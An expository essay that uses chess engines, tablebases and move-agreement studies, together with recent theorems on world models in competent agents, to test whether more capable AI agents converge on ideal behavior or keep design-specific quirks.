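# Do more capable agents converge on ideal behavior or keep the quirks of their design?

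## The claim and the game engines used to test it

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions to reach a goal. A chess program, for example, chooses moves in order to win. Two chess programs can use very different methods, and when both are weak, the methods show in their play as habits and characteristic mistakes. Some writers on advanced AI hold that these traces fade as agents grow more capable, so that an agent's particular algorithm matters less and the ideal solution to its task becomes the best guide to its behavior. The ideal solution means the result and the choices that perfect play or a perfect answer would give. This view appeals to forecasters because they cannot inspect the algorithm of a system that does not exist yet, but they may be able to work out what an ideal agent would do in its place.

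Chess allows an unusually clean test. Its rules define success, and endgame tablebases (computed databases) give the result of perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces. Strong chess engines (programs that play the game) differ considerably in design, and anyone can download several and give them the same positions.

### Efficient agents

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* states the claim most carefully. Arbital was a wiki on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote much of it. The entry probably dates from about 2015, when Yudkowsky signed a companion entry. It calls an agent efficient, relative to an observer and within a domain, if the agent never makes a real error that the observer could systematically predict.

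For beliefs, efficiency means the observer cannot predict the direction of the agent's errors. A superintelligence might not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but a human should not expect to know in advance that its estimate will be 10 percent too high. The superintelligence could follow any reasoning that revealed the bias to the human and correct its estimate. For actions, efficiency means the agent's strategy does at least as well, by the agent's own preferences, as the best strategy the observer can think of.

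An efficient agent can still be wrong, even often, as long as the observer cannot predict how. A program may therefore be efficient relative to a beginner but not to a grandmaster. In Arbital's chess example, the observer is an ordinary player, who should explain a modern program's move only by its chance of winning, and never by saying "it likes to move its pawn". If the move looks odd, the player should conclude that the program is about to do very well, or that the move they expected was worse than it looked. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* contrasts this with an engine from 1985, which might lose to a decent amateur and might visibly move its queen more often than winning required. By 2015, on this account, an unaided human could no longer detect any such tendency.

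Yet Arbital, the source of the claim, did not count chess programs as efficient relative to the best humans, even though the programs were far stronger and won nearly every game. A program's move that looked like a mistake could still be one, and people were willing to consider that a human might have found a better move.

The hydrogen argument also has a premise that engines mostly fail to meet. It assumes that the agent can form any model of the world that a human can, including a model of its own biases. A chess engine cannot read an article about the positions it misjudges. The nearest thing is a narrow mechanism such as the "Correction History" in Stockfish 18, which adjusts the engine's evaluations using patterns that turn up during its search. Engines therefore show what skill does to quirks when general self-knowledge is missing, which is a harder test than the one Arbital had in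 mind. (Whether forecasters should rely on efficiency at all is a separate dispute, which began in the comments on Arbital itself.)

### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, makes the related claim that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. Anyone who could predict where Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, would move next could play at least as well by making the same moves. But the stronger the program, the more confident an observer can be that it will win.

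Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a recent version of the claim in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, an answer on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They could not predict the chess engine Stockfish 17's moves in a match against them, but they could easily predict that it would win. They expect that as AI systems acting in the real world get smarter, their exact actions will become harder to predict, but it will become easier to predict that they will achieve their goals.

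The principle excludes predictions made with machine aid, since anyone with a copy of an engine can run it to find its move. Surprise is not good evidence of skill either. Yudkowsky (2015) pointed out in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a program might be hard to predict because it searches unfamiliar possibilities, even though it is less competent overall than the human watching it.

### Four versions of the claim

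"More capable agents behave more like the ideal" can mean at least four things. As capability grows:

1. The outcome becomes predictable.
2. Errors against the ideal solution become rare.
3. Different agents make the same choices.
4. Blind spots disappear, a blind spot being a class of positions or questions on which an agent errs in the same way again and again.

Evidence for one of these can be worthless as evidence for another. The first can hold while the third fails, for a reason Yudkowsky gave in 2008 in *Belief in Intelligence*. Suppose a local friend drives a visitor to the airport in a strange city. The visitor has no idea which way the friend will turn at each intersection, but can be confident of arriving because the friend wants to reach the airport and is competent to get there. A second friend, just as competent, might take entirely different streets. In chess, too, many sequences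 of moves lead to a won position, so two engines can choose different moves on move ten and both beat the same human.

Chess engines are also much stronger than they need to be to beat humans. In its notes for version 11, the Stockfish team estimated that the engine, on an ordinary four-core processor, could play level with the human world champion using a thousandth of the champion's time. An engine that strong can make many second-best moves against a human without putting the result in doubt. We can therefore predict the winner while knowing very little about how good the individual moves will be, and even less about which moves they will be.

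Vinge's Principle does not count against the third version, because it concerns what a weaker observer can predict. Two strong engines could agree with each other on every move and still be equally unpredictable to a human opponent.

Either of the second and fourth versions can also hold without the other. Suppose an engine errs in only one position out of ten thousand, but those positions are all of one recognizable kind. An opponent who knows about this blind spot can steer the game there, so the engine is not efficient in Arbital's sense relative to that opponent. Errors could instead be fairly common but have no pattern, and then the fourth version would hold while the second failed. Finally, agents can agree without matching the ideal, since two agents can learn the same mistakes from the same data.

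### How Stockfish and Leela choose a move

Most of the chess evidence compares two open-source engines, Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero (Leela or Lc0). Both search a tree of possible continuations, in which each position is called a node. The tree is far too large to search to the end, and the standard solution goes back to *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, by the mathematician Claude Shannon. A program looks some moves ahead and scores each position it reaches with a formula called an evaluation function. It then works backward, assuming that each side will choose the move that is best for itself, a rule known as minimax.

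Stockfish uses alpha-beta search, which skips branches that cannot change the result. Suppose the search has found that move A guarantees a score of at least +0.3, in units of roughly a pawn. It then turns to move B and finds a reply that leaves Stockfish at −0.5. The opponent could always choose that reply, so B is worth at most −0.5, and the search can skip the other replies to B. With about 35 legal moves per position, a full search eight moves deep (four by each side) ends in over two trillion positions. Alpha-beta search needs about three million of them if it tries the best moves first.

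Stockfish approximates that ordering by searching one move deep, then two, then three, and using each pass to sort the moves for the next. It stores results so that it has to search a position only once, even if two routes lead there. It also searches unpromising moves less deeply. Unlike the basic alpha-beta rule, which never changes the answer, this shortcut can make it miss a good move. At the end of each line, Stockfish generally follows captures until the position is quiet, then scores it with NNUE, a small neural network that has been part of the engine since 2020. The name is a reversed acronym for "efficiently updatable neural network". A chess move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program adjusts the sums in the first layer instead of recomputing them. This makes the network fast enough for a huge search. On the highest-end hardware, Stockfish 18 can search over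 500 million positions per second. When time runs out, the engine plays the move with the best score.

Leela examines far fewer positions and spends much more computation on each. Its design follows AlphaZero, the program with which the AI company DeepMind beat Stockfish in 2017. A large neural network takes in a position and produces two things: a policy, which is a probability for every legal move, and a value, which is an estimate of the game's result. Leela uses these in a Monte Carlo tree search, which in outline repeats the following steps many thousands of times:

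1. Start from the current position and move down the tree, at each node taking the move with the highest total of Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n). Here Q is the average value found so far behind the move, P is the probability the policy gives it, N is the number of visits to the node, n is the number of visits to the move, and c is a constant.
2. On reaching a position that is not yet in the tree, run the network on it once and store the policy and the value.
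3. Carry the value back up the path and update the average for every move along it.

When the search ends, Leela normally plays the move with the most visits. The second term in the sum directs visits to moves that the policy rates highly but the search has rarely visited, and it shrinks as a move's visits increase. A move with a policy probability near zero gets hardly any visits, so Leela can miss it even if it is the only winning move. Stockfish might find that move because it searches so many positions.

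The two designs should therefore fail in different places, and Leela's developers have described one such failure in its older networks. Those networks were convolutional, so information spread across the board step by step, from each square to its neighbors. Lc0's *Transformer Progress* (2024) reports that they had trouble with ideas that involve squares far apart, such as several pieces lined up behind one another. The team moved to transformers, the network type behind modern language models, partly for this reason. The weakness came from the architecture and persisted in an engine already far stronger than any human.

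### Ratings, and where the engines stand in late 2026

Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, measure the strength of chess players and engines. If one player is rated D points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game is 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A gap of 100 points gives an expected score of 0.64, a gap of 200 gives 0.76 and a gap of 400 gives 0.91. Only the differences between ratings are meaningful. An engine's rating reflects its results against other players and does not measure its distance from perfect play.

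Stockfish 19 came out on 5 September 2026, according to the build log at NextChessMove (2026). The Stockfish team measured a gain of up to 44 Elo over version 18, which means an expected score of about 56 percent against it. The new version won more than three times as many game pairs as it lost, where a game pair is two games played from the same opening with colors swapped.

An engine that loses a pair must have made a mistake in at least one of the two games. Perfect play from a given opening always leads to the same result, and White's and Black's scores for that result add up to one point. An engine that never worsened the result it could force would therefore score at least one point from playing both sides. The strongest engine available still loses some pairs, so it still makes such mistakes, though pair counts cannot show how often.

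Stockfish has also won twelve seasons in a row of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the best-known engine tournament. Leela lost ten of those finals, every season from 18 to 28 except Season 22, scoring between 41.5 and 48 points out of 100, according to the results in Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. In Season 29, which ended in April 2026, a newer engine called Reckless replaced Leela in the final and lost 59–41. Leela may not have fallen behind by much. One poster in the forum thread *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026) noted that it had scored 50 percent against Stockfish in that season's top division, though another, Uri Blass, thought there were too few games for this to count.

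These scores come from openings chosen to favor one side heavily. According to an African Chess Confederation report on Season 23, organizers needed such openings because the top engines had become so hard to separate. The gap between Stockfish and Leela would look smaller from the normal starting position.

### Quirks that cost nothing and quirks that lose value

Here, a quirk is a choice or error that comes from how an agent was built or trained and that the ideal solution does not require. Some quirks do not affect the result. Under perfect play, every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss, and a move that keeps that result is value-preserving. If five moves all keep the win and an engine regularly picks the one with the queen, it has a harmless habit, whereas a queen move that turns the win into a draw is an error.

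Arbital's example doesn't separate quirks that lose value from quirks that don't. An engine that moves its queen more often than winning requires may or may not be playing worse moves. Arbital defines efficiency for actions by how much of its goal an agent achieves, so even a perfectly efficient engine could favor pawn moves whenever one is tied for best. "It likes to move its pawn" would then correctly explain the choice, and an observer might even use it to predict moves. Quirks like this that lose no value count against only the third of the four versions of the claim. Quirks that lose value count against the second, and against the fourth when they recur in the same kind of position.

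Telling the two apart requires knowing the true value of the position before and after the move. An engine's own score cannot serve as this value because it may contain the error in question.

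## What a perfect solution settles about an agent's choices, and what it leaves open

Backward induction finds the true value of a chess position by starting from finished games and working toward the beginning. A player in checkmate has lost. A position is a win for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position the opponent loses, and a loss if every move leads to a position the opponent wins. Any other position is a draw.

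This is the minimax rule again, applied to the actual results of finished games instead of an evaluation function's estimates. It gives every position a value because chess games cannot go on forever. A player can claim a draw when a position occurs for the third time, or after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Endgame tablebases store the results of this calculation for endgames with few pieces. Nobody can carry out the full calculation from the starting position, so that position's value remains unproved. Kenneth Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* describes a near-universal belief that it is a draw.

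Schwalbe and Walker (1997) show in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo did not use backward induction in his 1913 work on chess, although textbooks often credit him with the method. They also show that the clear statement that every position is won for one side, won for the other or drawn came from László Kalmár some fifteen years later. A modern version of the theorem, which they quote, guarantees that backward induction gives a unique solution if no player receives the same payoff at two different endings. Chess does not meet this condition, because it has a vast number of possible endings and only three payoffs. The solution therefore fixes the value of a position but often not the move.

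### An endgame with several winning moves

Suppose White has a king on b6 and a queen on c2, Black has a king on b8 and a rook on d1, and it is White's turn. The quickest win begins with a queen check on c7. Black's only legal reply is king to a8, and the queen can then checkmate on a7, b7 or c8. We can show that the check wins by working backward from checkmate. Those three checkmates are lost for Black, so the position just before them is won for White. Black's only reply to the check leads to that position, so the check wins.

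White can also capture the rook or give check from h2. Both lead to checkmate within three moves. But moving the queen to d2 lets the rook take it, and White then loses. The check on c7, the capture and the check from h2 have the same value, so a perfect player may choose any of them. A player in a lost position has even more freedom, because every legal move still loses.

A program with access to the exact value of every position still needs a rule for choosing among equally good moves. *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024) describes a Connect Four search that has this access. When several moves share the best value, the search picks the one closest to the center column. If two are equally close, it picks the one on the left. This quirk is harmless and would persist even with perfect play.

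### How often two perfect players should agree

Suppose a position has k equally good moves, and two perfect players each pick one at random. The chance that both pick one particular move is 1/k · 1/k. They can coincide on any of the k moves, so they agree with probability 1/k. Over N test positions with k₁, k₂, … , k_N good moves, their expected move agreement (the share of positions in which they choose the same move) is

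(1/k₁ + 1/k₂ + … + 1/k_N) / N.

The players' agreement rate is the average of 1/k, where k is the number of good moves in a position. This can be far from 1 divided by the average k. If half the positions have one good move and half have nine, the players agree 56 percent of the time, because they always agree when only one move works. Dividing 1 by the average of five good moves would give only 20 percent.

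Ferdy and Laskos (2019), in *Why all Lc0 runs result in such similarity of quiet moves selection?*, a thread on a computer chess forum, used this reasoning to interpret tests of real engines. Kai Laskos supposed that 60 percent of positions have one best move and 40 percent have two. Two perfect players would agree in 60 + 40/2 = 80 percent of positions. An imperfect player who finds the best move in 70 percent of the first kind of position and one of the two best moves in 80 percent of the second would agree with a perfect player in 0.7 · 60 + 0.8 · 40/2 = 58 percent of positions. So agreement with a perfect player rises with strength but levels off well short of 100 percent.

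By the same arithmetic, two imperfect players of this kind who err independently choose the same best move in about 42 percent of positions (0.7² · 60 + 0.8² · 40/2). Any further agreement must come from choosing the same wrong move.

Uri Blass objected in the thread that many positions, perhaps most that arise in games, have more than two equally good moves. An engine that picked a perfect move at random might then agree with Stockfish or Leela less than half the time. The starting position is an extreme case. An engine author who posts as cosmobobak considers all but two of White's twenty opening moves to be drawn. If that is right, two perfect players choosing at random would open with the same move one time in 18.

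Ferdy, another poster, tried to find out how common near-ties are by having Stockfish score its two best moves in 8,238 test positions. In about 60 percent of them, the scores were less than a quarter of a pawn apart. But close scores do not establish equal values, because one of the moves may turn a draw into a loss. Two moves with very different scores may also both win. Laskos had run into this problem when he collected positions that Stockfish 10 scored within 0.05 pawns of zero. Leela's scores for the same positions varied with a standard deviation of about 0.4 pawns. Outside the tablebases, nobody knows k, so the formula gives a firm number only for small endgames.

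Even where k is known, the result is a ceiling only on the agreement the ideal solution can explain. Perfect players with fixed habits could agree on as few as 60 percent of Laskos's positions, if they always broke ties in opposite ways, or as many as 100 percent, if they used the same rule. Agreement above 80 percent would therefore show that they shared a way of breaking ties as well as an ideal. With imperfect players, shared mistakes could also push agreement above the ceiling. Low agreement is just as ambiguous, since two players can differ often without either making an error.

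### Rival definitions of perfect play

So far, "perfect" has meant never worsening the result. Many players would also expect a perfect player to win quickly, but there are several ways to measure speed. In the endgame above, a program that minimizes the distance to checkmate gives check on c7. A program that minimizes the distance to "conversion", meaning checkmate, a promotion or a capture that simplifies to a won endgame, takes the rook instead. Even the stricter goal of mating as soon as possible can leave ties, because after the check on c7 the program can still choose among three mating moves.

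A third measure counts the moves until the next capture or pawn move, because either one resets the fifty-move count. Minimizing it can produce absurd play. In another forum thread, *DTM50*, Schüle and Nordlandia (2019) discuss a position in which White has a king on a6, a queen on d2 and knights on a1 and h4, against a king on c8 and a pawn on h5. Moving the white king to b6 forces checkmate on the next move. According to a passage quoted in the thread, the engine Houdini 4, using a tablebase built on this measure, instead gave away its queen on d8. Black had to capture the queen, which reset the count. White was still winning, but with checkmate on move 85.

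A player also has to make progress, and can keep a won position without getting closer to winning. Nine men's morris is an old board game in which players form rows of three. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) points out that a program that chooses its moves deterministically from a database of values can return to an earlier position and never finish. Kalmár had proved that a player who can win can do so without repeating a position, but a table of only wins, draws and losses does not show which moves to choose. In chess, the problem disappears if "position" includes the fifty-move count and the record of earlier positions, because delaying too long then changes the value from a win to a draw and counts as an error.

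Under another definition, used in the work on nine men's morris, a game is "ultra-strongly solved" when a known strategy also improves the chance of beating the theoretical result against a fallible opponent. Two moves that both preserve a draw may differ greatly in how likely they are to lead to a win against such an opponent. Blass noted that a player who picks among drawing moves at random may let even weak opponents draw easily.

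Regan's account of a match from the 1970s shows how much this can matter to the losing side. Ken Thompson had built a table for the endgame of king and queen against king and rook, and he challenged the grandmaster Walter Browne to win it against his program. The program's position was lost against perfect play, so none of its moves could be an error if judged only by the result. But it chose moves that delayed the loss of the rook, and Browne failed to win on his first attempt. After extensive study, he won on his second by capturing the rook on the fiftieth move, the last one allowed.

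cosmobobak takes the idea further by imagining two optimal players. One never worsens the theoretical result and otherwise chooses arbitrarily. The other maximizes its expected score against the particular opponent it faces. Against Stockfish, the second player would be willing to make a theoretical blunder if it knew that Stockfish would fail to punish it. cosmobobak guesses that the two would be thousands of Elo points apart when measured against an opponent such as Stockfish. Whatever the size of the gap, the two ideals can directly conflict: the best move by one standard can be an error by the other. A player that never errs by the tablebase could also have a lower rating than Stockfish, if it kept drawing with opponents whom Stockfish would beat.

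The result-preserving definition is the most useful for testing engines, because a tablebase can show whether a move meets it without any assumptions about the opponent or which kind of speed matters. It also accepts the most moves, so it is the least helpful for predicting which one an agent will choose.

### What near-optimal performance forces an agent to know

Near-optimal performance may reveal more about what an agent has learned than about which of several good actions it will take. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem about what such performance reveals. They define a world model as an estimate of how the environment responds to actions. For any state s and action a, P is the true probability that the next state will be s′, and P̂ is the estimate of P that an observer can extract from the agent's policy, its rule for choosing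 actions.

The theorem assumes a finite environment with at least two actions, in which the probabilities never change and every state can be reached from every other. It also assumes that the agent observes the state fully and chooses its actions deterministically. The theorem does not apply directly to a chess game, because captured pieces do not come back and so some positions cannot be reached from others.

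The agent must also be competent at many goals. Each goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. The number of steps is the goal's depth. For every goal up to depth n, the agent must satisfy a regret bound:

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) · P(best possible agent succeeds).

Here δ is the failure rate. One of the paper's examples is a maintenance robot that must either fix a machine or find an engineer. If the best plan would succeed 80 percent of the time and δ is 0.05, the robot must succeed at least 76 percent of the time. The theorem requires only this competence, not the axioms about rational preferences that coherence arguments rely on.

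For any n above 1, the agent's policy then determines an estimate with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 if the agent can handle goals of depth 51, and about 0.03 if it can handle depth 501. Agents that perform well on long tasks must therefore carry similar information about their environment, no matter how their designers built them.

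The proof extracts this information from which option an agent pursues when given either-or goals. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple version. The agent has n tries at an action. It can aim for the action to lead to s′ exactly r times or exactly r + 1 times, and its first action reveals which. The higher count is more likely whenever P is greater than (r + 1)/(n + 1). Suppose n is 9 and P is 0.64. As r rises from zero, an optimal agent prefers the higher count until the choice is between six and seven, when it prefers six. An observer can infer that P lies between 0.6 and 0.7, and estimate it as 0.65. A less competent agent may switch at the wrong point, which makes the estimate less precise.

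Real agents are unlikely to meet the regret bound for every goal. Richens and colleagues tested a milder condition in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely on some goals at every depth tested, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The observers' procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n. This result is encouraging, but the environment was far smaller than any an advanced AI system would face.

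Lu and colleagues proved that the uniform bound is a very strong assumption. They considered deterministic agents that choose using only the current state and the goal. If such an agent is not optimal, then for any δ below 1 there is some goal, perhaps a very deep one, on which it violates the bound. A rough intuition is that small shortfalls compound, so an agent that does 95 percent as well as the best possible agent on one step does only about 8 percent as well on fifty such steps in a row.

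Their alternative is to certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, using only goals that depend on that transition. For δ below 0.5, the error is then at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ).

With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 50, this gives about 0.04, compared with about 0.11 from the earlier formula. A practical drawback of the certificate is that the algorithm needs the true probability to check the agent against it. An agent certified on some transitions may still be badly wrong about others.

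Even the original theorem allows such gaps when events are rare. If an event's probability P is 0.001, δ is 0.1 and n is 51, the permitted error is about 0.007, nearly seven times the probability itself. An agent could treat the event as impossible and still satisfy the bound. Richens and colleagues also proved that even optimal behavior need not reveal anything about the probabilities if an agent pursues only one-step goals.

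The theorem also takes the agent's goals as given, so it doesn't determine what an agent will want. It doesn't show that the agent uses the information in its policy to plan, either. And it allows the agent to choose either of two plans that are about equally good. Suppose the maintenance robot would succeed 80 percent of the time by attempting the repair and 78 percent of the time by looking for an engineer. With δ = 0.05, it may do either. If the two plans had exactly the same chance of success, even a robot with δ = 0 could choose either one, and two robots with the same perfect model of the building could make opposite choices every time.

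## How often different chess engines choose the same move

Chess programmers began measuring move agreement to catch plagiarism. Around 2010, altered copies of a few strong engines were circulating as original work, and Don Dailey, who helped write the engine Komodo, wrote a tool to detect them. The tool gives each engine the same 8,238 positions, stops it after a fixed time on each one (often a tenth of a second) and records the move it prefers. It then calculates the percentage of positions in which two engines chose the same move.

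In *Pairwise Analysis of Chess Engine Move Selections Revisited*, Hair used the tool to investigate whether engines by different programmers could agree very often without extensive copying. Most of the high-scoring pairs he found involved an open-source engine, which suggested to him that one program derived from the other. Testers eventually treated 60 percent agreement as suspicious. A 2019 survey on chess programmer Ed Schröder's website, rebel13.nl, calls this threshold a political line because some testers had wanted 55 percent and others 65.

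These percentages depend heavily on the positions tested, so they are comparable only within one set of positions. To catch copies, a tester needs positions in which independent engines would often choose different moves. Dailey's are mostly quiet positions from real games, with several moves that look about equally good. It is uncertain how he picked them, but Whittington and Schröder's *Similarity Report 2019 Addendum* mentions a suggestion that he took them from computer games in which neither side was ahead by more than a pawn. On easier positions, most engines find the same move. In his documentation on rebel13.nl, Schröder calls the agreement on a well-known set of 1,500 test problems alarming and explains that the problems are too easy.

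An engine does not always choose the same move when it searches a position again. A poster in the forum thread *Similarity Detector Available* found that the engine Houdini repeated its own choices in about 75 percent of the tool's original positions, but in about 97 percent of a replacement set. When two moves have nearly the same score, a few milliseconds can change which one the engine chooses when time runs out. This timing noise causes some of the disagreement between any two engines. Sampling error is smaller. With 8,238 positions, a result near 50 percent has a standard error of about half a percentage point.

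### Engines with no common ancestor

In *Comparing move choices of chess search engines* (2005), Levene and Bar-Ilan tested two leading commercial engines of the time, Fritz 8 and Junior 9. They gave each engine 15 and then 30 minutes per position and recorded its five highest-ranked moves. The engines' choices differed substantially from each other, and both differed substantially from the human choices recorded in an opening book. Because the engines had so long to search, the disagreement cannot have come from a lack of time. The test used only the starting position and one standard set of positions, and Levene and Bar-Ilan called their results preliminary.

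The 2019 survey compared 135 engines, all of them alpha-beta programs, in about 9,000 pairs. Schröder limited every engine to looking one move ahead, which in effect switched off the search, so the survey compares evaluation functions rather than complete engines. Engines with no known connection agreed on roughly 30 to 40 percent of moves. According to the survey, this is because an average position offers about three sensible moves, and unrelated evaluation functions coincide about as often as if each picked one of the three at random.

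Some engines in the survey became much stronger and much more similar to their rivals at the same time. Shredder gained over 300 Elo points between versions 12 and 13, and its agreement with the nearest versions of Stockfish rose from about 45 to 65 percent. Houdini gained 180 points between versions 4 and 5, and its agreement with Stockfish 7 rose from 40 to 62 percent. The survey concludes that it makes sense to borrow from stronger evaluation functions, and such sudden jumps fit borrowing better than convergence on the best moves.

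Komodo's history also counts against convergence. Its rating rose from 2932 to 3235 between versions 1 and 8. If good evaluation functions approached a single ideal, Komodo should have become more like Stockfish, which was also improving. Whittington and Schröder repeated the survey on 160,000 new positions and found that Komodo's choices gradually became less like Stockfish's until version 9, when agreement rose by about 15 percentage points. Stockfish also diverged from its own earlier versions. Versions released about one year apart agreed on 74 percent of moves, but versions nine years apart agreed on only 39 percent, no more than unrelated engines do.

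Search affects how often engines agree, however. Schröder also ran ten complete engines on Dailey's positions at several thinking times: Stockfish 10, two Stockfish derivatives and seven engines not derived from Stockfish. At a tenth of a second per move, Stockfish 10 agreed with those seven on an average of 50 percent of moves, according to figures Schröder posted in *Similarity tester*, a 2019 forum thread. At 2.5 seconds, the average was 58 percent, according to the results on rebel13.nl, and Stockfish 10 agreed more often with each of the seven.

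Agreement also rose with thinking time on a set of 10,000 middlegame positions separate from Dailey's. Stockfish's average agreement with the same seven engines was 55.7 percent at a quarter of a second and 58.4 percent at one second, according to two tables on rebel13.nl. Schröder was unsure what to make of such increases, but he thought they might be logical, since more time generally means better moves. A deeper search can correct some of the mistakes in an evaluation function, so engines with different evaluations may choose the same move.

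All ten engines use alpha-beta search, though, and their developers read one another's code. A comparison with Leela, which searches and evaluates positions differently, is a harder test of whether stronger engines converge.

### Three training runs of Leela

Kai Laskos made such a comparison in May 2019, in the forum thread by Ferdy and Laskos. He used Dailey's positions and began with late networks from three separate Leela training runs. Leela learns mainly by playing against itself, and a run's early games influence what it learns later. Laskos expected the runs to develop different preferences, because a network can become good at chess in many ways.

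The three late Leela networks agreed with one another on 71 to 75 percent of moves, while Stockfish 10 agreed with a newer development version of Stockfish on only 63 percent. The Leela networks agreed with the alpha-beta engines on 36 to 50 percent of moves. Agreement was lowest with the old engine Fruit 2.1 and highest with the newest versions of Stockfish.

Laskos then checked whether the networks had been alike from the start and found that they had not. A network from early in one run agreed with the late networks on about half of moves, and it agreed no more often with the late network from its own run (48 percent) than with those from the other two. A partly trained network from another run agreed with the late ones on 61 to 63 percent of moves. So the networks' move choices differed widely early on and became more similar with training.

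When Leela had three times as long to think, enough to examine 2,000 to 2,500 positions per move, agreement among the late networks rose by another point or two. Laskos also added a late network from a fourth run. It had half as many layers as the others but still agreed with them on about 70 percent of moves.

### Stockfish with more time

Laskos next gave the development version of Stockfish more computing power and left the other engines' settings unchanged. Stockfish's three settings were a tenth of a second on one processor core, half a second on four cores, and three seconds on four cores. The third setting allowed about 120 times as much computation as the first. The table gives the percentage of moves on which Stockfish agreed with each engine.

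| Compared with | 0.1 s, 1 core | 0.5 s, 4 cores | 3 s, 4 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late Leela network | 49.7 | 53.2 | 55.9 |
| Partly trained Leela network | 48.8 | 50.8 | 50.5 |
| Early Leela network | 43.1 | 43.6 | 43.3 |
| Stockfish 10 (0.1 s) | 63.2 | 60.9 | 55.0 |
| Komodo 12.3 (0.1 s) | 50.2 | 50.1 | 47.1 |
| Ethereal 11.25 (0.1 s) | 52.1 | 50.8 | 47.5 |
| Fruit 2.1 (0.1 s) | 37.5 | 37.2 | 34.8 |

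The late networks from the other runs gave almost the same results as the one in the table. At its strongest setting, Stockfish agreed with a late Leela network about as often as it did with Stockfish 10 or with its own fastest setting (55.4 percent).

The early Leela network is the best control in this experiment because it ran in the same program and on the same positions as the late networks. Giving Stockfish more computation increased its agreement only with networks that had trained for longer, not with the early one. If a longer search had just moved Stockfish toward moves that all Leela networks tend to choose, its agreement with the early network should have increased too. Stockfish improved by searching more and Leela by learning from more games, yet both improvements led to some of the same moves. This is probably because those moves are better, although only a comparison with endgame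 tablebases could confirm it.

The convergence is slow and far from complete. Stockfish's agreement with the late network grew by roughly one percentage point with each doubling of Stockfish's computation. At that rate, reaching the 75 percent agreement typical of two late Leela networks would take about 20 more doublings, or a million times as much computation, and the trend may not last that long. We shouldn't expect full agreement anyway, since even perfect players can fall well short of it.

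Improvements to the program did even less than extra time to make engines choose the same moves. In August 2019, the forum user Branko Radovanović suggested that if Leela's style was close to the "chess truth", alpha-beta engines should gradually approach it, and Stockfish 10 should be nearer to it than earlier versions. Schröder ran a test and reported very low similarity between Stockfish and Leela. Radovanović saw no real difference between Stockfish 8 and Stockfish 10 in the results and withdrew the suggestion. In Laskos's data, the same two versions differ by only about two percentage points. Chris Whittington, who had analyzed the survey of 135 engines, doubted the premise, replying that if chess is a draw, there are many ways to reach one.

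### Did Stockfish leave its own family?

Laskos drew a tree diagram that grouped the engines by similarity. With three seconds and four cores, Stockfish moved from the alpha-beta branch to the Leela branch, and Laskos called it a Leela "wannabe". The diagram exaggerates the shift because he kept the other alpha-beta engines at a tenth of a second. Stockfish's agreement with Stockfish 10 fell from 63 to 55 percent partly because it now searched for much longer than Stockfish 10 did. Its agreement with its own fastest setting fell in the same way, so a drop in agreement does not by itself show that an engine has moved away from its family.

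When the rivals also get more time, as in Schröder's results, Stockfish 10's agreement with seven unrelated alpha-beta engines rises, reaching 58 percent at 2.5 seconds on one core. In Laskos's experiment, the closest setting is the middle one, with two seconds of processor time, where Stockfish agreed with the late Leela network on 53 percent of moves. The two experiments used slightly different software and different versions of Stockfish, so the gap of about five points is only a rough estimate of how much the type of engine matters.

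Engines that share most of their code or training seem to agree more often than engines that share only a search method, such as alpha-beta. In Schröder's test at 2.5 seconds, Stockfish 10 agreed with its two derivatives on 70 and 72 percent of moves, compared with 58 percent for unrelated engines of the same type. The late Leela networks also agreed with each other more than with other engines, by a similar margin.

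### Why the Leela networks agree so often

Strength cannot explain all of the agreement among Leela's late networks, because a very strong Stockfish agreed with them much less. Laskos listed several other possible causes, including the networks' shared program and similar training runs. He also pointed out that the networks might have learned to pick the same move even when it wasn't the best one.

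Networks that run in the same program can still disagree often. The early network used the same program as the others but matched them only half the time. FireFather's list of results in *sim03* includes Fat Fritz, a network from outside the Leela project that can run inside Leela's program. It agreed with Leela's own network on 56 percent of moves, while Laskos found 71 to 75 percent agreement between training runs. FireFather's settings may have differed from Laskos's, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but the difference is large.

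One poster in Ferdy and Laskos's thread had seen a related suggestion on Leela's chat server that a tenth of a second gives Leela hardly any time to search, so it mostly plays the move its policy ranks first. The test would then mostly compare the networks' policies. This is probably true of the shortest setting, but it does not explain why the networks agreed slightly more when they had more time to search.

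The training recipe is harder to rule out as a cause of agreement. All the runs used the same general type of network and the same method of learning from self-play, so they may have shared blind spots. Comparing one Leela network with another cannot show whether they choose the same move because it is good or because they share a habit.

Even when chess engines are trained the same way, chance can lead them to prefer different moves. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath and colleagues, 2021) compared four training runs of AlphaZero, the engine on which Leela is based. The runs differed only in their random seeds, the numbers that determine the network's initial state and the random choices made during training. In the Ruy Lopez, an opening in which White's third move brings a bishop to b5, some runs came to prefer answering with a knight move to f6, and others with a pawn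 move to a6.

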